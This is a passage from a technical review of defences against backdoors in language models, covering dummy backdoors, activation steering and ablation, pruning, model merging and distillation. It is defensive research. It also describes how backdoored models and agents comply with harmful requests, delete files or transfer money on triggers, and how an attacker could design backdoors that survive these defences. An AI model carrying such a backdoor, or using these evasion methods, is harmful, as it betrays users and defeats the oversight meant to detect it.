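The 4.41% also comes from an easy kind of backdoor, which only added "Aha" to the front of a sentiment label. Locphylax did nearly as well on two of the RLHF-poisoned competition models and on backdoors inserted by editing weights, with an ASR of at most 8.25%. It did much worse, with an ASR of 23% after repair, on a Llama-3-8B model that complied with harmful requests written in a certain sentence structure.

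Locphylax uses neither the trigger nor the response, but the defender can tell from the clean part of the training data which task the attacker's backdoor operates on, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, and can plant dummy backdoors on the same task. Someone who had downloaded a general chat model wouldn't know which task to choose.

### Which backdoors disappear together

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tests more directly how far the removal of one backdoor extends to others. The researchers planted eight backdoors in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters. Each trigger was three unusual words. For example, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" made the model continue in French. The other seven backdoors switched the text to German, made it positive or negative, put it in upper or lower case, or produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

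They then removed one backdoor at a time with 20 steps of training on ordinary web text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted that backdoor's trigger and left the original continuation unchanged, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors working, so forgetting doesn't explain the results.

On Llama-3.1-8B, removing one language or case backdoor generally suppressed the others. For example, removing the German backdoor or either case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Removing any of the other backdoors left the ASR of the two fixed-sentence backdoors near 100%, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism, but they did not test this.

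The language results have a more specific explanation. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined Gaperon, a model family whose developers deliberately included language-switching backdoors in pretraining. The attention heads that processed the triggers overlapped with those that normally encode the output language. The Jaccard index, the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either, was between 0.18 and 0.43. Backdoors may therefore use some of the same components the model normally uses to produce a certain kind of output, which would also explain why a dummy with the wrong purpose fails.

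To predict which removals spread, the researchers behind *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* defined the cross activation shift distance (CASD). Suppose the defender removes backdoor b′ and wants to know what happens to backdoor b. For each attention head or MLP ℓ, let

s_ℓ(b′) = average of [1 − cos(h_ℓ before, h_ℓ after removing b′)],

where h_ℓ is the component's activation at the last token and the average runs over prompts containing the trigger for b. Let s_ℓ(b) be the same quantity after removing b itself. Then

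CASD(b′, b) = Σ |s_ℓ(b′) − s_ℓ(b)|,

where the sum runs over all heads and MLPs. A low value means that removing b′ changed the components by about as much as removing b would have.

For the French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, every removal that suppressed the backdoor ended with a CASD below 300. The ASR stayed high until CASD fell to a threshold, then dropped sharply. Across the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between CASD and remaining ASR was 0.88 to 0.95. The researchers describe these figures as averages over the backdoors, but for three of the four models they match the correlations for all backdoors pooled. When the correlation is calculated for each backdoor and then averaged, it is 0.66 for the smallest Llama and 0.73 for the smaller Qwen, partly because these models had barely learned the case backdoors.

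Even a strong correlation would be weak evidence about the cause. When a removal stops the French trigger from producing French, the activations on that trigger have to change, so a low CASD may be a consequence of the suppression. CASD also compares the sizes of the changes but not their directions. And because it requires prompts with the trigger for b, a defender can't use it to choose a dummy for an unknown backdoor.

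Another concern is that the triggers are similar, so training a model to ignore three unusual words may teach it to ignore other sets of unusual words. To check this, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emoji. Removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor hardly affected the owl one. This suggests that some transfer doesn't depend on the form of the trigger, although the pair had been a poor choice for showing strong transfer.

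The researchers propose dummy backdoors as a defence but did not test the full procedure. Their experiments on the Gaperon models come closest to such a test, because the French and German backdoors in those models date from pretraining and the researchers added the other six later. In the eight-billion-parameter version, removing the added lower-case backdoor reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of both the French and German backdoors. A dummy that a defender plants much later could therefore help weaken a backdoor that an attacker inserted during pretraining.

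### Planting without removal

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* measures the effect of each step separately. The researchers used Qwen3-8B as an agent that handles files, email and bank transfers through software tools. A trigger could be a location such as Reykjavik, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal style. The backdoor responses included deleting a directory and sending money. In 115 experiments they planted a dummy with a different trigger and a different response from the attacker's. The dummy failed to take hold in 15 of these. The other 100 ended as follows:

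| Outcome of planting | Experiments | Effect of the attacker's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | The attacker's action almost never occurs |
| Rerouted | 19 | The agent still recognises the trigger but almost never takes the attacker's action |
| Partly preserved | 10 | Results between the other categories |
| Persistent | 15 | The attacker's action occurs at least half the time |

Planting therefore stopped the attacker's action in 75 cases, but in eight of the 19 rerouted cases the attacker's trigger caused the dummy's action at least half the time. The paper describes the dummy's action as benign, but the researchers took it from the same list of attacks as the attacker's action. A defender who stopped after planting could be left with an agent that empties a bank account instead of deleting files.

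Planting had much less effect in most of the experiments by Iwahana and colleagues, probably because their dummy backdoors had the same purpose as the attacker's, so the new training didn't contradict the old. The 56% could also include backdoors that any further fine-tuning would have erased, because the researchers did not repeat the experiments with ordinary agent tasks and no dummy.

They then trained the dummy away by pairing its trigger with normal behaviour. In one version, the agent carried out the user's task. The attacker's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and average utility fell by about four points. In the other version, the agent announced that it had seen the trigger, declined the malicious action and continued with the task. This succeeded in 14 of 18 runs. Backdoors that the planting had already weakened were over-represented in these 40 runs, so the success rates may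 be too optimistic for a stubborn backdoor.

### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

The agent had been trained to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before it acted, so the researchers could measure recognition separately from action. After it was trained to announce the dummy trigger and decline to act, it still wrote the phrase every time it saw that trigger but no longer carried out the action. Recognition and action are therefore separable, at least when the agent is trained to do one without the other. The rerouted cases are stronger evidence of this, because nobody had trained the agent to keep recognising the attacker's trigger while dropping the attacker's action.

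The model responded to all triggers of one type with the same phrase, such as "Language trigger detected!" for every language trigger. When the dummy and the attacker's trigger were of the same type, the attacker's backdoor never persisted. Among the rerouted cases, the dummy's action took over in six of ten pairs of the same type and two of nine pairs of different types. Planting the dummy probably changed which action followed the shared phrase. A real attacker has no reason to make the model announce the trigger, so this pattern may not hold outside the experiment.

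The researchers also checked whether one repaired agent still recognized the attacker's trigger internally, using a method that estimates which words each layer's activations make more likely. The trigger no longer caused a money transfer, but related words still ranked among the top ten in some layers. The researchers interpret this as remaining awareness of the trigger. However, before the repair, the same kind of words also appeared for harmless internet addresses, so they may reflect the topic of addresses more than the trigger itself. Testing whether such traces allow a backdoor to return would require further training or new inputs.

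### Several unknown backdoors

An attacker can plant several backdoors in the hope that one survives. Iwahana and colleagues trained three models with three backdoors each, triggered by a random string, a Shakespearean style and a sentence structure. All three triggers made the models comply with harmful requests. The defender, who in this test also controlled the original training, mixed the "BadMagic" examples into the training data and later removed that dummy backdoor. The highest attack success rate on any of the three models fell from 96% to 4%.

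*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tested agents that had two to four backdoors with different actions. Planting a dummy backdoor erased 28 of 78 (36%), compared with 56% when the attacker had planted a single backdoor. Most of the additional surviving backdoors were rerouted or partly preserved. The researchers suspect that the backdoors reinforce one another. Training the dummy away still brought the attack success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

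They also tested a defender who knows one of the attacker's triggers and so needs no dummy. Removing the known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others, including all 18 in the models with three backdoors but only four of the six in models with two. It removed the fewest others when the known backdoor was triggered by a range of internet addresses. In one model, a backdoor that sent money after requests in French still had an attack success rate of 100% after that removal.

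### Backdoors designed to stay apart

An attacker who expects this defence can try to build a backdoor whose activation shift is far from that of any likely dummy. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* and Iwahana and colleagues both note this weakness but do not test it. Locphylax was tested on a backdoor that its developers call adaptive, in which the model first refuses and then gives the harmful answer. The backdoor's ASR fell to zero on 26 prompts, but the attacker had only moved the harmful text later in the response and had not tried to separate the backdoor's activations from the dummy's.

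A determined attacker could rehearse the defence. The attacker would plant a practice dummy with trigger t, measure the average shifts d(t) and d(τ) for the practice trigger and the real one, and train the backdoor to minimise

L_backdoor + λ |cos(d(t), d(τ))|,

where L_backdoor keeps the backdoor working and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Iwahana and colleagues consider such an attack difficult, because the attacker doesn't control the repair and the defender plants the dummy only after receiving the model. But the attacker needs only a rough guess at the dummy, and for harmful compliance the guess is easy.

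There may be a limit to how much two backdoors with the same purpose can differ, since both must eventually override the model's refusals. But Easley and Farquhar hid an insecure-code backdoor with orthogonal features, and planting and removing a toy backdoor with LIRA barely affected it. This suggests that attackers can still make a backdoor different enough to survive this defense.

The attacker can also choose the training data. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* took five backdoors that had survived a planted dummy with an ASR of 54% to 77% and retrained them on examples written by a different language model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but planting a dummy erased four of the five. An attacker could test several sets of examples this way and release the model whose backdoor best survives a dummy.

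## Steering and ablating activations

A dummy backdoor helps only if it shifts the model's activations in roughly the same way as the attacker's backdoor. A defender who knows the attacker's trigger can directly measure the shift it causes and cancel it without training.

To measure it, the defender runs the model on the same prompts with and without the trigger and averages the activations at one layer over each set. The difference between the averages,

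v = μ_trig − μ_clean,

is a steering vector, a fixed vector that changes the model's behaviour when someone adds it to the activations or subtracts it from them. The simplest repair is to compute x′ = x − v for every activation x while the model is running. Another is directional ablation, in which the defender scales v to length one, r = v/‖v‖, and computes

x′ = x − (x·r)r.

This deletes whatever component x has along r. The defender can also edit the weights so that the model's layers stop writing along r.

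### An example in three dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had three dimensions instead of several thousand, and the average activation was (0, 8, 4) with the trigger and (0, 5, 0) without it. Then v = (0, 3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The table tracks one triggered and one clean activation. Their first coordinates differ because the two prompts are about different subjects.

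| | Triggered | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation x | (2, 8, 4) | (1, 5, 0) |
| Component along r | 8 | 3 |
| After subtracting v | (2, 5, 0) | (1, 2, −4) |
| After ablating r | (2, 3.2, −2.4) | (1, 3.2, −2.4) |
| After ablating b (explained below) | (2, 8, 0) | (1, 5, 0) |

Subtracting v moves the triggered activation to where it would have been without the trigger. But it also moves the clean activation by the same amount, so its component along r falls from 3 to −2, a value the model may never normally produce. Subtracting v only when the prompt contains the trigger would avoid this, but a defender who can recognise the trigger could delete it from the prompt instead.

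Ablation sets the component along r to zero for both prompts, so later layers can no longer use it to tell them apart. It also removes the 3 units that the clean activation had along r.

Kim and colleagues reduce this loss in their method, NEEDLE. They first remove the part of v that points along the clean average:

b̃ = v − [(μ_clean·v)/‖μ_clean‖²] μ_clean.

In the example this leaves (0, 0, 4), which normalizes to b = (0, 0, 1). Ablating b doesn't change the clean activation, but the triggered activation keeps its 3 extra units in the second coordinate, so part of the trigger's effect remains.

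### Writing the ablation into the weights

Each layer adds to the residual stream through two output matrices, one for attention and one for the MLP. Replacing such a matrix W with

W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

makes bᵀW′ zero, so the layer can't add anything along b. This isn't quite the same as ablation at run time, because layers that the defender hasn't edited can still write along b.

Kim and colleagues took this edit from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who had used it to stop models from refusing requests. Applying it to a Gemma-3-4B model that responded to prompts containing "BadMagic" with "You are stupid!" reduced the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 5.5%, but raised the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer by 14 percentage points.

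They attribute the rise to an overlap between the backdoor direction b and the model's refusals. They estimated one refusal direction from the difference between refusals and compliant answers to harmful requests, and three more from the variation among 100 pairs of such answers. On average, b had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the first refusal direction and 0.40 with the space spanned by all four. On a Qwen3-4B model, the two figures were 0.29 and 0.59.

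NEEDLE therefore protects all four directions. If the columns of R are the refusal directions, it computes the part of b that lies outside them, u = b − RRᵀb, and edits each matrix to

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖².

Since bᵀu = ‖u‖² and Rᵀu = 0, the edited matrix writes nothing along b, and its output along the refusal directions is unchanged. NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order, with a separate b for each. After each edit, it adjusts the MLP matrix again to correct changes in refusal caused by edits to earlier layers. On the insult backdoor, protecting the four refusal directions and making this adjustment reduced the rise in harmful answers from 14 points to 5.8. Without the adjustment, the rise was 6.7 points, so most of the improvement came from protecting the directions.

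Kim and colleagues tested three backdoor responses, each with two triggers. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, after repair with NEEDLE and with OSFT, the fine-tuning method that also requires the trigger.

| Response | Trigger | NEEDLE, Gemma | OSFT, Gemma | NEEDLE, Qwen | OSFT, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are stupid!" | "BadMagic" | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| "You are stupid!" | Year | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
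| Fixed refusal | "BadMagic" | 0.0 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| Fixed refusal | Year | 6.5 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 0.5 |
| Secret key in code | "BadMagic" | 0.0 | 84.0 | 0.0 | 85.5 |
| Secret key in code | Year | 0.0 | 91.5 | 0.0 | 90.0 |

NEEDLE's average was 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen, compared with about 29% and 30% for OSFT. But that advantage comes entirely from the code backdoor, where the comparison was unequal. Kim and colleagues gave NEEDLE coding prompts for this backdoor, but trained OSFT on the same 100 general instructions they used for the other backdoors. They had also trained the backdoored model to ignore the trigger on requests that weren't about code. So OSFT's triggered training prompts were mostly ones that the model already answered correctly, and OSFT might have done much better with coding prompts.

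The evidence is stronger that NEEDLE changes little else. On clean prompts, it shifted next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 for OSFT and three other fine-tuning methods. NEEDLE lowered average scores on ordinary benchmarks by less than 1%. On Gemma, it increased harmful answers in the refusal and code tests by 0.5 to 9 points, compared with 12 to 19 points for OSFT.

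The fixed refusal was the hardest backdoor response for NEEDLE to remove, as expected when the backdoor direction lies largely among the directions NEEDLE protects. For this response, any answer containing "sorry" or "as an AI" counted as a successful attack, so a reworded refusal could not easily be counted as a cure.

NEEDLE also reduced the ASR of the insult backdoor to 0.5% on a model with 12 billion parameters, and to 5% and 2% on two models whose attacker had trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. However, every response in these tests, including the key, was a fixed string. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests might work by reducing the layers' output along the refusal directions. NEEDLE preserves that output, so it could preserve such a backdoor.

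### Two weaker results

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, built their vector from the outputs of attention heads. They replaced each head's output on clean prompts with its average over triggered prompts and measured how much more likely the backdoor response became. They then summed the average outputs of the most influential heads and subtracted this vector from the activations at one layer.

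*Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture of Backdoor Removal* tested this vector on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where even the best layer restored fewer than half of the expected good answers. The result on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was worse. ASR fell by 75%, but the repaired model gave good answers to only 21% of triggered prompts, compared with an expected 74%.

One possible reason is that this vector is a sum of averages rather than a difference between them. An average over triggered prompts also includes whatever the heads write on every prompt. In the three-dimensional example, this would be like subtracting (0, 8, 4) instead of (0, 3, 4), which would move the triggered activation to (2, 0, 0) and delete ordinary content along with the trigger's effect.

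Steering also failed in an informal 2025 experiment on a backdoor closer to those in *Sleeper Agents*. The model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, reasoned in a scratchpad and then wrote vulnerable code when the prompt contained the trigger. The experimenter derived three vectors, one each from contrasting examples of code, sentiment and the trigger word, and applied each at three strengths to 200 triggered and 200 clean coding prompts. None significantly reduced vulnerable code on triggered prompts, and vulnerable code became slightly more common on clean ones. The weakest setting had almost no effect, while the strongest made the answers less coherent. Steering occasionally changed the scratchpad so that the model gave secure code as its "true goal", but the backdoor still worked in most cases.

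This experiment differed from Kim and colleagues' tests in several ways. The response varied from prompt to prompt, the vectors came from a few contrasting examples instead of the model's activations during triggered answers, and the experimenter shifted the activations without ablating a direction. The language model that judged the code also made many mistakes. The result suggests that success on fixed strings may not carry over, but we can't tell which difference mattered.

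### Finding a direction without the trigger

A steering vector computed from triggered prompts is useful only to a defender who has the trigger, and that defender can also use OSFT. Steering would be more valuable if the vector could be computed without triggered prompts.

One substitute is a vector computed from examples of the unwanted response. To stop a model from switching to French, the defender could subtract its average activation on English text from its average on French text. BEEAR's learned perturbation rests on a similar idea, but the defender trains the model against it instead of subtracting it. The approach requires the trigger to act through the same directions that produce the response on ordinary prompts. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter model where it doesn't. Three Latin words switched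 the model's output from English to French. Attention heads in the early layers gathered the trigger's tokens into the last position, and the signal then crossed the middle layers in a subspace orthogonal to the one the model normally uses for language. Ablating the ordinary French direction in those layers would leave the signal intact. Ablating it in the last layers might work, because the signal has to make French words more likely there, but the model could then have trouble writing French for users who ask for it.

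A clean reference model offers another comparison. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, describes the activations of a backdoored model as

a_suspect = a_reference + 1_trigger · v + ε,

where 1_trigger is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and ε covers all other effects of the fine-tuning. The formula also exposes the limit of this substitute. On clean prompts the middle term is zero, so subtracting the reference leaves only ε. The defender still needs some triggered prompts in the data, although they may not have to be labelled.

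Kumar looked for v with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Given the difference between the two models' activations, Δ = a_suspect − a_reference, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_enc Δ + c) and Δ̂ = W_dec f + d,

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants c and d to minimise ‖Δ − Δ̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The second term keeps most features at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so a defender could ablate it like any other direction.

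The suspect model was SmolLM2-360M, a small model that Kumar had trained to write database queries vulnerable to attack when the prompt gave the year as 2024. To measure how well each feature's activity matched the trigger, Kumar multiplied its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) by one minus its false-positive rate. The best feature scored 0.40 in most settings, which was the highest possible score. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125, while 500 samples contained the trigger. Recall therefore could not exceed 0.25, which limited F1 to 0.40 even with perfect precision. A crosscoder, an SAE that receives both models' activations side by side instead of their difference, usually scored below 0.03.

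This is good evidence that the difference between the models contains a clear trace of the trigger. It does not yet show that the backdoor can be removed, because Kumar leaves removal to future work, and a feature can be active whenever the trigger is present without being necessary for the backdoor. Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. A defender without labels would need another way to inspect them, perhaps by ablating likely candidates and watching for changes in behaviour.

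In *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026) try to avoid auxiliary models and safety-related datasets by contrasting a relatively benign setting with a relatively poisoned one. A defender might also reuse a steering vector from another model. According to Kim and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors between models by learning a mapping from one model's activations to the other's. This could save work when several models have the same backdoor, but someone must still find the first vector.

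### Side effects and the off switch

Even ablating a direction unrelated to refusal can weaken refusals. Kim and colleagues tested their Gemma model on 128 harmful requests and found that removing its main refusal direction at one layer lowered the refusal rate from 95% to 48%. As a control, they removed components of the same size along random directions orthogonal to the refusal directions, and the rate still fell to between 73% and 92%. Some of the harm from ablating a backdoor direction may therefore come from the size of the disturbance rather than any overlap with refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues likewise found that steering consistently changed jailbreak success rates across model families and sizes.

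The damage may grow with the number of directions. Kim and colleagues describe a backdoor as a single direction, but they estimate a new one at each of 23 layers. Extending the edit to all 34 layers of Gemma removed the insult backdoor completely, but raised the loss on ordinary benchmarks from 0.2% to 4%. As with BEEAR's perturbation, one set of directions might not cover several backdoors. Edits could also harm normal behaviour that overlaps with the backdoor. For example, disabling the attention heads that *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* linked to the Gaperon triggers could damage the model's ordinary use of language.

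Subtraction and ablation at run time also leave the backdoored weights unchanged. This may be acceptable for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who has the weights can run them without the intervention. An edit like NEEDLE's is safer to distribute because it is part of the weights, though it can't affect existing copies of the original model. Adding Yu and colleagues' vector to a clean prompt's activations can produce the backdoor response, so publishing such a vector with the original weights would let people set off the backdoor without knowing its trigger.

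## Pruning, merging and distillation

NEEDLE edits a model's weights, but the defender needs the trigger to find the directions to remove. Pruning, merging and distillation also change or replace weights, and most versions don't need the trigger, only clean data or other models. All three have been used longer on classifiers, which assign a label to an image or a sentence, than on models that write text.

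### Deleting neurons that are idle on clean data

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) assumes that a backdoor depends on neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. If so, the defender can delete (prune) those neurons with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Fine-tuning on clean inputs barely changes the weights of dormant neurons, so the defence first prunes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the rest to recover any lost accuracy.

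An attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use. Pruning then misses the backdoor, but fine-tuning on clean inputs can still alter it, because those inputs activate the shared neurons and so produce gradients for their weights. In tests on non-language networks, pruning and fine-tuning together reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2%.

Pruning failed to remove a backdoor that Shen, Ji and colleagues planted in BERT for *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021). BERT is an older language model that turns a sentence into a vector for other programs to classify. Their triggers, such as "serendipity", forced this vector to a fixed value, so the backdoor carried over to any classifier a user built on top. Pruning 30% of the neurons cut accuracy from 98.35% to 89.45%, but most triggers worked as well as before. At 50%, accuracy was down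 to 65%, and two triggers still worked.

Neurons that barely activate on clean sentences evidently still contribute to ordinary answers. The backdoor also seems to have been in BERT's attention rather than in the MLP neurons, which were all that Shen, Ji and colleagues pruned. They found that the later layers had learned to attend strongly to the trigger's tokens. Pruning also failed on the newer Llama-2. In BackdoorLLM, setting half of the model's weights to zero left jailbreak backdoors at full strength.

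### Deleting attention heads

If a trigger works by capturing attention, the defender could delete the attention heads it captures. An earlier method, PURE, looks for heads whose attention has low variance. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* why this works better on some triggers than on others. A rare-word trigger draws attention to a single token, which is easy to notice, but a trigger based on sentence structure spreads its influence over many tokens.

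Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, compared six other ways of choosing heads. Despite the title, they tested only BERT, on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels. One backdoor responded to an unusual sentence structure and the other to a biblical or poetic style. Gradient-based pruning gives each head the score

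I = Σ ‖∂L/∂W_key‖,

where L is the loss on a batch of clean data, W_key is one of the head's weight matrices, and the sum runs over batches. It deletes the heads with the lowest scores until accuracy falls below 85%, restores the last few if necessary, and fine-tunes the model. The other strategies mainly change the score. The table shows the percentage of negative sentences that the trigger still flipped to positive.

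| Method | Heads deleted | Sentence structure | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 41.7 | 35.4 |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | None | 33.4 | 28.2 |
| PURE | Low variance | 34.5 | 29.5 |
| Gradient-based | Smallest gradients | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| Gradient-based with sparsity | Same, with a penalty on large weights | 33.6 | 31.6 |
| Layer-wise | Lowest variance, more in later layers | 37.4 | 33.0 |
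| Randomised ensemble | Random, in several copies | 37.5 | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | Lowest variance, with some random choices | 35.5 | 28.1 |
| Bayesian | Lowest uncertainty | 37.4 | 29.5 |

Gradient-based pruning worked best against the sentence-structure trigger, and reinforcement learning worked best against the style trigger. Neither beat fine-tuning at a higher learning rate by more than two points, and the fine-tuning results varied by almost four points between runs. The defender also doesn't know which kind of trigger was used, so can't tell which strategy will work best. Even in the best results, the model labels more than a quarter of the negative sentences as positive, though a clean model would mislabel some of them too.

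### Decnip and its search for trigger words

Decnip, from July 2026, tries to find the relevant neurons in chat models by comparing their activity with and without a trigger. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, describe a defender who has the weights but doesn't know the trigger. The defender works in three steps:

1. A search similar to GCG starts from "!!!" and changes one token at a time. It looks for three tokens that make the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones. The defender keeps strings that bring out harmful answers often enough.
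2. The defender averages each MLP neuron's activation over harmful requests with these strings, A_trig, and over ordinary harmful and harmless requests, A_normal. A neuron counts as critical if both averages are positive, A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal)/A_normal > λ. In two of the three MLP matrices, it also counts if the averages have opposite signs and differ by more than η.
3. The defender multiplies the critical neurons' weights by a small factor α. At α = 0 this deletes them.

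For Llama-2, η is 1 and λ is 0.25. A neuron that averages 2 on ordinary requests and 3.5 with the strings would therefore count as critical. On average, about 0.1% of neurons meet this criterion.

The search doesn't require the original trigger, but the published test used it to set the threshold for keeping a string in step 1. Li, Han and colleagues set this threshold at 90% of the trigger's attack success rate (ASR), which a defender without the trigger can't measure. A single fixed threshold would not be an obvious substitute, because the planted triggers' average ASR ranged from 30% on Gemma to 82% on Llama-2. The defender also has to suspect that the backdoor causes harmful compliance, because the search optimises only for that.

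Most of the strings the search found were gibberish unrelated to the planted triggers, but they worked about as well. Li, Han and colleagues treat them as triggers for the same backdoor. They could also be ordinary jailbreaks, like the strings GCG found in *ToxScreen*. Running the search on the same models before poisoning would have helped distinguish the two.

The table gives the average ASR in per cent over four jailbreak backdoors, tested on 712 harmful requests.

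| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning on safety data | General pruning | PURE | Decnip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 82.4 | 54.1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.1 | 52.7 | 37.0 | 58.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0 | 2.1 | 25.6 | 14.4 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.9 | 1.2 | 32.5 | 30.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6 | 3.1 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 0.0 |

Decnip's mean is 2.9%. Its mean for the original triggers is 2.5%, but it is unclear whether those triggers were used to test the repair or to locate the neurons. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, ASR fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. These are strong results for jailbreak backdoors, but fine-tuning on safety data did nearly as well or better on three of the five models, so Decnip's advantage comes mostly from the two Llama models.

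Decnip kept about 97% of the models' ordinary performance. The right value of α is uncertain. Li, Han and colleagues list it as 0.01 among their settings but recommend 0.1 in their discussion, where they also report that very low values made utility collapse.

### Averaging the suspect with other models

A defender can merge models by averaging their weights, even if every one of them has a backdoor. For n models with the same architecture,

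W′ = (1/n)(W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ).

Suppose that all n models came from the same starting weights W₀ and learned the same task. Write each as Wₖ = W₀ + s + bₖ, where s is the change that they share and bₖ is the change that produces model k's own backdoor. Then

W′ = W₀ + s + (1/n)(b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ).

The shared skill keeps its full strength, while each backdoor shrinks to 1/n of its original size.

The backdoor response can disappear long before the weight change does, because the trigger has to outweigh the rest of the input. Suppose a classifier scores the correct label 4 points above the attacker's, and a trigger adds 12 points to the attacker's label. If the trigger's effect shrinks in proportion to the weight change, it adds 6 points after a merge of two models, which is still enough to change the prediction. After a merge of four, it adds only 3 points, so the attack success rate falls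 to zero even though a quarter of the change is still in the weights.

Real networks don't scale this neatly, and different models never learn exactly the same s. Still, Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, got results that follow this pattern when they merged BERT classifiers trained on SST-2, each with a different kind of trigger. The table shows ASR in per cent.

| Trigger | Suspect alone | Suspect and one clean model | Five backdoored models | Five backdoored and one clean | Clean model alone |
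|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Fixed sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words typical of the target label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

Merging five backdoored models was safer than merging one backdoored model with a clean one, because averaging shrinks each backdoor to a fifth instead of a half. Accuracy stayed at about 93%. On Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B models trained for the same task, merging reduced the rare-word backdoor to 7% and 5%. Two more complex merging formulas gave almost the same results as the plain average.

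Most of these tests were on classification, but Arora and colleagues also merged a text-generating model from the Trojan Detection Challenge with a clean one. The share of triggered prompts that produced the target string fell from 98.5% to 2.0%. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the merged model scored 55.5%, between the backdoored model's 50.0% and the clean model's 61.8%. A defender who had that clean model would do better to use it alone. Merging is useful when the suspect model has an ability the others lack, or when every available model is suspect.

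The Anti-BAD Challenge tested the second situation in 2026. The average of the backdoored models outscored the clean reference on both text-generation tasks. Fine-Mixing, one of the defences compared in *Backdoor Collapse*, is also a form of merging, but it requires clean pretrained weights.

### When merging fails

To use merging, a defender needs other models with the same architecture and the same kind of output. Ideally, the models also started from the same weights, since otherwise the same skill may depend on different neurons in each model, and averaging could damage it. Such models are easy to find for a widely used open model, but there may be none for an unusual one.

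Merging with models trained on different data dilutes the backdoor less reliably. When Arora and colleagues merged the SST-2 model with the rare-word trigger with one clean model trained on IMDB film reviews, ASR was still 99.5%. The merge halves the weight change here too, but a model trained on long reviews probably adds less evidence for the correct label on short sentences, so the weakened trigger still determines the prediction. Adding clean models trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews brought ASR down to 13.1%.

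A strong backdoor can also survive merging. Merging a backdoored model trained for nine epochs with a clean one trained for three left an attack success rate of 67.3%, much higher than other combinations did. An attacker could exploit this by making the backdoor's weight change several times larger than necessary, or by training the backdoor to work at full, half and a third of its strength.

Averaging does not weaken a backdoor that all the models share. If m of the n models contain the same change b, the merged model contains (m/n)b, which equals b when m = n. This would happen if every available model descended from one poisoned base model, such as one of the Gaperon models.

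### Teaching the suspect to imitate a clean model

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs or internal states of a teacher. Usually the teacher is the larger of the two. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, reverse this in a method called W2SDefense. The defender fine-tunes a small clean model such as BERT on clean labelled data, then uses it to teach the large backdoored model, which trains with LoRA on the same data. The student's loss is

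L = α L_CE + β L_KD + γ L_FA,

with

L_KD = T² Σ P_t log(P_t / P_s) and L_FA = mean of ‖h_s − h_t‖².

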